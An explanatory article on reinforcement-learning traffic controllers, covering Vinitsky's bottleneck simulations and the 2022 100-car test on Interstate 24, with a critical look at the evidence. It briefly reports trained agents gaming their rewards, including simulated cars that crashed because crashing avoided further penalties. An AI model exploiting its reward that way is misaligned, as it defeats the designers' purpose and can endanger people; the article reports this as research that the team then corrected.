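Giving every car the same reward ought to make them cooperate. On an open road it doesn't, because a car stops collecting rewards when it leaves. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with two cars at a bottleneck, each of which can go or wait:

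- If both go, they cause congestion and each gets 1.
- If one goes and the other waits, traffic flows well and each gets 2.
- If both wait, nothing moves and each gets 0.

The best outcome is for one car to go and the other to wait, and neither could then do better by switching. But suppose the car that goes leaves the road and gets 0, while the one that waits still gets 2. Waiting is now at least as good as going, whatever the other car does. If both wait, neither gains by going first, so traffic stands still. Each car still pursues the same total, but it can collect more of it by staying on the road.

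Vinitsky and colleagues addressed this by sending each departing car back to the entrance during training, so that every car kept benefiting from good traffic flow. They turned this off for the tests, in case the cars had learned to exploit re-entering the road. They decided against rewarding cars after they left because those rewards would depend mostly on what other cars did later and would be harder to learn from.

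### Comparison with traffic lights

The team compared the learned controllers with ALINEA, an established rule for ramp signals. ALINEA aims to keep the number of vehicles in the bottleneck near a chosen value, n_crit. Every 30 seconds it updates the inflow q that it will allow:

new q = old q + K(n_crit − n)

Here n is the average number of vehicles in the bottleneck over the last 25 seconds, and K sets how strongly the rule reacts. The signals turn q into a cycle of red and green. Green always lasts four seconds, enough for two vehicles per lane, so each cycle admits eight vehicles across four lanes. Admitting 2,000 vehicles an hour requires a 14.4-second cycle, with 10.4 seconds of red.

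The learned controllers matched ALINEA, an algorithm for controlling traffic signals, only when 40 per cent of vehicles were automated and the controllers had the largest set of observations. Signals achieve the same outflow without automated cars, and the Bay Bridge already has signals. The case for automated cars is therefore strongest at bottlenecks that have no signals.

Vinitsky and colleagues also hand-designed a version of ALINEA for automated cars, in which the cycle length becomes the time an automated car waits before entering the bottleneck. The difficulty is that human drivers follow it in, and nothing can stop them partway through the group. If a fraction p of cars are automated, an average of 1/p − 1 human-driven cars follow each automated one. That average is 1.5 when 40 per cent of cars are automated and 19 when 5 per cent are.

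Vinitsky and colleagues assume that the bottleneck jams when more than 11 cars enter together. When 20 per cent of cars are automated, two groups of five can enter at once. At 10 per cent, two groups of ten are too many, so one has to wait until the other is nearly through. At 5 per cent, even a single group of 20 is too large. The hand-designed rule can only make groups wait longer, which wastes capacity between them. The learned controllers beat the rule at every penetration rate, even when the rule had 40 per cent of the cars to control.

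The learned controllers were also sensitive to the share of cars that were automated. A network trained with 10 per cent automated cars did significantly worse at 40 per cent than one trained at 40 per cent, because it held cars back for too long. Training on random penetration rates between 5 and 40 per cent largely solved this. With the largest set of observations, the resulting controller delivered about 1,850 vehicles an hour throughout that range, so it would not need data on how many cars around it were automated.

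### Lane changes and simulated drivers

All of these 2020 results come from simulations in which cars could not change lanes. When the team allowed lane changes without retraining the network, outflow fell sharply if few of the cars were automated. Human drivers moved into whichever lane an automated car had just released, so the automated cars still waiting in other lanes no longer held them back. The effect was smaller when more cars were automated, because another automated car soon reached the front of the queue.

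Cars in SUMO change lanes instantly, which may exaggerate the problem. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest painting lines that forbid lane changes before the merge, which is cheap but depends on drivers obeying them. Their first attempts to train the network with lane changes allowed did not produce particularly strong results. This is a serious weakness, since automated cars will at first be a small share of traffic.

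The simulated drivers also followed a simple rule, driving as fast as possible while keeping enough distance to stop if the car ahead braked as hard as it could. *CARL* (2024), a later study of mixed traffic, identifies modelling human drivers accurately as a challenge for any such test in simulation.

The group also trained a separate controller for each road layout. *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which cites the 2018 bottleneck paper, proposes an approach that does not depend on the layout and a benchmark for comparing methods.

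Vinitsky's thesis moves from the bottleneck to a full-scale model of a section of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles. Learned controllers sharply improved fuel economy in this model, but the simulated waves were very unrealistic. Vinitsky concluded that the model needed more detailed data. For the controller that later ran on real cars, the group built a simpler simulator from recorded drives on the highway where the test would take place.

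## The 100-car test on Interstate 24

In the week of 14 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium sent 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24, southeast of Nashville, Tennessee, in an experiment it called the MegaVanderTest. The road carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day, and stop-and-go waves form there every rush hour. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) give the expected share of automated vehicles in traffic as 1 to 3 per cent, or 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles for each automated one, compared with twenty in the earlier Tucson experiment.

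The fleet consisted of 97 Nissan Rogues and a few Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, report that 702 people answered the call for drivers and 170 came to the training. They drove in rotation, in assigned lanes, on two overlapping loops. The team first planned a single loop, but so many cars leaving at the same exit might have caused a queue. The controllers worked only on the westbound side, towards Nashville, where the morning jams form.

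Tennessee's transport department and Vanderbilt University had finished a camera system called I-24 MOTION on the same road in October 2022, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). Its 276 cameras, on poles 110 to 135 feet tall, film about four miles of highway, and software turns the video into a record of each vehicle's position and speed. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) describes the system as a measuring instrument and a testbed for experiments in live traffic.

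The average trace of a vehicle covers only 311 metres and 18 seconds, because bridges hide vehicles and the software loses track of them between cameras. The cameras did not measure fuel use, so the team estimated it from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road.

### The planner and the car

The control system had two layers. A central program, the Speed Planner, sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile phone network, and a controller in each car determined how the car responded to them.

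The planner's main source was INRIX, a commercial traffic data service, which gives one average speed for all lanes on each stretch of about half a mile. The data are updated every minute but are roughly three minutes old. A wave moves about a kilometre in that time, so its position in the data is well out of date. The planner therefore predicted current speeds from the recent INRIX history, then corrected the prediction with reports that the fleet's cars sent every second. Those reports also showed how speeds differed between lanes.

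The target speed at a point x is the average of the estimated speed v over the next stretch of road, of length w:

target(x) = (1/w) ∫ v(y) dy, from y = x to y = x + w

Suppose w is one kilometre, and traffic ahead is moving at 60 mph for the first half of it and 20 mph for the second. The target speed is 40 mph, so the car slows down and opens a gap before it reaches the jam. Where the planner detected a standing bottleneck, it also set up a zone of lower speeds upstream, designed with reinforcement learning, to reduce the flow of traffic into the bottleneck.

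The Rogues were harder to control than the Tucson car. Their internal network did not accept the team's commands, and the controller could not read the distance to the car ahead. Matthew Bunting, who had driven in Tucson's experiment B, worked with colleagues to build a circuit board that imitated presses of the ACC buttons on the steering wheel. A small computer in each car could then change the ACC's maximum speed and choose one of its three gap settings, which correspond to about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The factory system still did the braking and accelerating, and its safety features stayed on.

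### What the network learned

A trained neural network chose the settings. It received the car's speed, the planner's target, the current ACC settings and a signal showing whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres. At lower speeds it also received the targets for points 200 metres, 500 metres and a kilometre ahead, along with the car's recent speeds and accelerations.

The group trained the network in a single-lane simulator, in which the first car replayed a real drive recorded on I-24 and simulated human drivers amplified its changes of speed. This avoided having to model the whole highway, and took far less computing. The reward at each step was

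r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃E − c₄I

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed and v* the planner's target. E is the average fuel use of the automated car and the human drivers behind it. I is 1 if the gap is too short or too long and 0 otherwise, and the constants c₁ to c₄ set the weight of each penalty.

Jang and colleagues reached this formula after several failures with an earlier controller that set the car's acceleration directly. When the reward counted only the automated car's own fuel use, simulated cars left enormous gaps, and some crashed because crashing avoided further penalties. Counting the fuel used by the 24 cars behind, and training over a longer period of driving, stopped the crashes. The reward still needed a penalty on large gaps, because a car saves the most fuel by stopping.

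The final controller combined two networks. One worked well in waves but slowed free-flowing traffic from 72 mph to 52 or less in simulation, so a second network took over above 60 mph.

With 4 per cent of cars automated, the combined controller cut fuel use per mile by 17 to 23 per cent in the simulated wave scenario, depending on the version of the planner. The best hand-designed alternative saved 12 to 15 per cent. In another simulation, based on a congested drive on I-24, the learned controller raised miles per gallon by only 9 per cent. The simulations assumed a single lane and a larger share of automated cars than the 1 to 3 per cent expected on the road.

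After test drivers complained, the team limited the speeds the network could set. Each setting could be at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and had to be between 20 and 73 mph. At an average of 30 mph, the network could set a speed from 20 to 35 mph.

These limits left it little control in the slowest traffic. At 7.5 m/s (about 17 mph), the speed that worked best in Tucson, it could set the ACC only between 20 and 22 mph. Below 15 mph, the setting was always 20 mph. Since the setting is a maximum speed, a car in slow traffic followed the one ahead, and the network could change only the size of the gap. Jang and colleagues note that ACC can itself produce stop-and-go waves. The system was therefore better suited to slowing cars before they reached a wave than to calming traffic inside one.

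### The test week

The team revised the software overnight as problems appeared, and little of the week went to plan, according to the log published by Jang and colleagues.

| Date | Main fleet | Problems recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 November | More than 80 Rogues with ordinary ACC | In five trial cars, delays in changing ACC settings and no usable planner data |
| Tuesday 15 November | None, because of bad weather | None |
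| Wednesday 16 November | More than 80 Rogues with the learned controller | Planner offline for about ten minutes; some eastbound locations mistaken for westbound |
| Thursday 17 November | More than 80 Rogues with the learned controller | Planner slow to respond, or not responding |
| Friday 18 November | 100 cars with the learned controller | None |

Controllers were engaged 38 per cent of the time on Wednesday and 78 per cent on Thursday. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to drivers growing more comfortable with the system and to more reliable communication with the planner. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the log, where the main fault on Thursday was that the planner often failed to respond.

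### Did the fleet smooth traffic?

The stop-and-go waves did not disappear, and Lee and colleagues had not expected them to with so few automated cars. Their maps of fuel use on Wednesday and Thursday show waves travelling back through the fleet, but the researchers also point to places where the cars may have helped.

One wave, at about 7 a.m. on Wednesday, weakened as two cars with active controllers passed through it, grew as four inactive ones did, and weakened again when several active cars arrived. This suggests that the controllers helped, because the comparison is within a single wave. But the researchers picked out this wave after seeing the map, and they don't say how many waves grew despite active cars or shrank without them.

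Their other example is a patch of high fuel use at about 8:25 that morning, where all the controllers were inactive. Thursday had no similar patch or cluster of inactive cars. Part of the patch lies on a hill that raises fuel use on both days, and drivers may have switched off their controllers because traffic was bad. The planner's ten-minute outage could also have made the controllers inactive. That would make the patch stronger evidence, since a server fault has nothing to do with traffic, but the log does not include the time of the outage.

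Jang and colleagues looked for an effect across the whole data set. They acknowledge that nobody can know how traffic would have behaved without the fleet, and that the days differed too much for a fair comparison. So they sorted vehicles by their distance behind the nearest engaged automated car, in steps of 50 metres, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on the last three days. Each step contained more than 2.5 million data points. Speed variation and fuel use per second were lowest close behind an automated car and rose steadily with distance.

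Average speed also rose with distance from the automated cars, which complicates the result. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the automated cars driving more slowly to open gaps. But all cars are closer together in dense traffic, so a vehicle near an automated car is more likely to be in congestion, and speed would rise with distance even if the automated cars had no effect. A slow car also burns less fuel per second, but not necessarily less per mile.

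A narrower comparison avoids some of this. For Friday's data, Jang and colleagues excluded traffic faster than 23 m/s and measured how widely the remaining vehicles' speeds and accelerations were spread. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the data and calculated the determinant of its covariance matrix, which is larger when the spread is wider. The determinant was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind an automated car, 29 per cent lower than the 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. Because the determinant grows with the square of the area the data cover, the area was about 16 per cent smaller. This is better evidence of smoothing than the fuel figures, although slow traffic also varies in density.

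The comparisons between days add little evidence. Jang and colleagues report that speed varied less on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday, but Tuesday's weather was bad, and in one caption they describe Friday's variation as higher than Tuesday's. No analysis of the fleet includes a measurement of the fuel it saved across the whole highway.

### One car with an explicit controller

The clearest measurement comes from one of the 100 cars. On Wednesday between 8 and 9 a.m., it ran a controller that the team had written as equations rather than trained. Hayat and colleagues used a Toyota RAV4, which can measure the gap to the car ahead with its factory sensors and accept acceleration commands directly. The controller calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest.

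The first keeps the car below a safe speed:

v_safe = √(2b(h − s₀ + v_L²/(2b_L)))

Here h is the gap, s₀ a minimum distance, and v_L the speed of the car ahead. The constants b and b_L are the hardest braking that the automated car and its leader can manage. At v_safe, the automated car could still stop in time if its leader braked as hard as possible. With a gap of 30 metres, a minimum distance of 5 metres, a leader at 10 m/s and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for both, the safe speed is 20 m/s. (The formula assumes that the car starts braking at once.)

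The second acceleration brings the car's speed towards a target. The planner supplies this target if its data are available. Otherwise, the target is the leader's average speed over roughly one stop-and-go cycle, plus a correction if the gap has become too long. The PI controller used in Tucson relied on a similar idea, but averaged the automated car's own speed.

The third handles braking by the leader. The controller assumes that the leader will keep braking at the same rate until it stops, and finds the gentlest constant braking that avoids reaching the minimum distance:

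braking = v² / (2(h − s₀ + v_L²/(2d)))

where v is the automated car's speed and d is how hard the leader is braking. Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, again with a gap of 30 metres and a minimum distance of 5. If the leader brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop. The automated car has those 25 metres plus the 25 in the gap, so it needs to brake at only 1 m/s². The driver behind then faces a slowdown half as sharp. Hayat and colleagues want the car to react quickly but as little as possible, and this rule does both.

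The researchers compared vehicles behind the automated car with vehicles ahead of it, which it could not have influenced. Over 1.4 kilometres behind the car, the variance of speed was 50 per cent lower than in front. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical speed fluctuation was about 29 per cent smaller. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres behind the car, and oscillations returned at around 600 metres.

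Drivers tend to amplify disturbances, so traffic behind the car should have been rougher than traffic ahead of it. It was smoother, which is good evidence that the car damped a disturbance. But this result comes from one car on one morning, and a wave can also weaken for other reasons, such as vehicles changing lanes. Other cars in the fleet were also on the road and may have contributed.

The 600-metre distance helps explain why the full fleet's effect was so hard to see. If each vehicle in dense traffic takes up 20 to 30 metres of its lane, 600 metres holds 20 to 30 vehicles, near the lower end of the practical limit of 20 to 40 that Cui and colleagues had estimated. Keeping traffic smooth would therefore require an automated car about every 600 metres in the lane, or roughly 3 to 5 per cent of vehicles. The fleet was expected to make up 1 to 3 per cent of traffic, and on Wednesday its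 controllers were off more than half the time.

### Cars or signs

The planner does much the same job as variable speed limit signs, but it sends instructions to cars moving with the traffic. Signs reach every driver and need no special vehicles, but drivers can ignore a sign more easily than a slow car in front of them.

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes a learned version of this fixed control, in which speed-limit controllers trained by reinforcement learning were used on I-24. The published analyses of the 100-car test do not compare the fleet with signs, so they can't show whether the cars or the signs would smooth the same traffic better or at lower cost.

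Bayen and his co-authors see existing cars as the way to reach a useful penetration rate. Lee and colleagues, with Bayen as last author, wrote the main paper on the test. They consider it a strength that their system runs on several makes with different sensors, and argue that a controller for a single model would have less potential impact. Hayat and colleagues, also including Bayen, say that their use of factory sensors could make large-scale implementation possible.

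Both arguments address only the hardware part of the problem. The team had to decode messages that manufacturers keep secret and install its own electronics in every car, so wider use would probably need the manufacturers' cooperation. Drivers would also have to leave the system on, although much of the benefit goes to the people behind them. The MegaVanderTest's drivers were hired and trained to leave it on, but on the first day with the learned controller it was engaged 38 per cent of the time.
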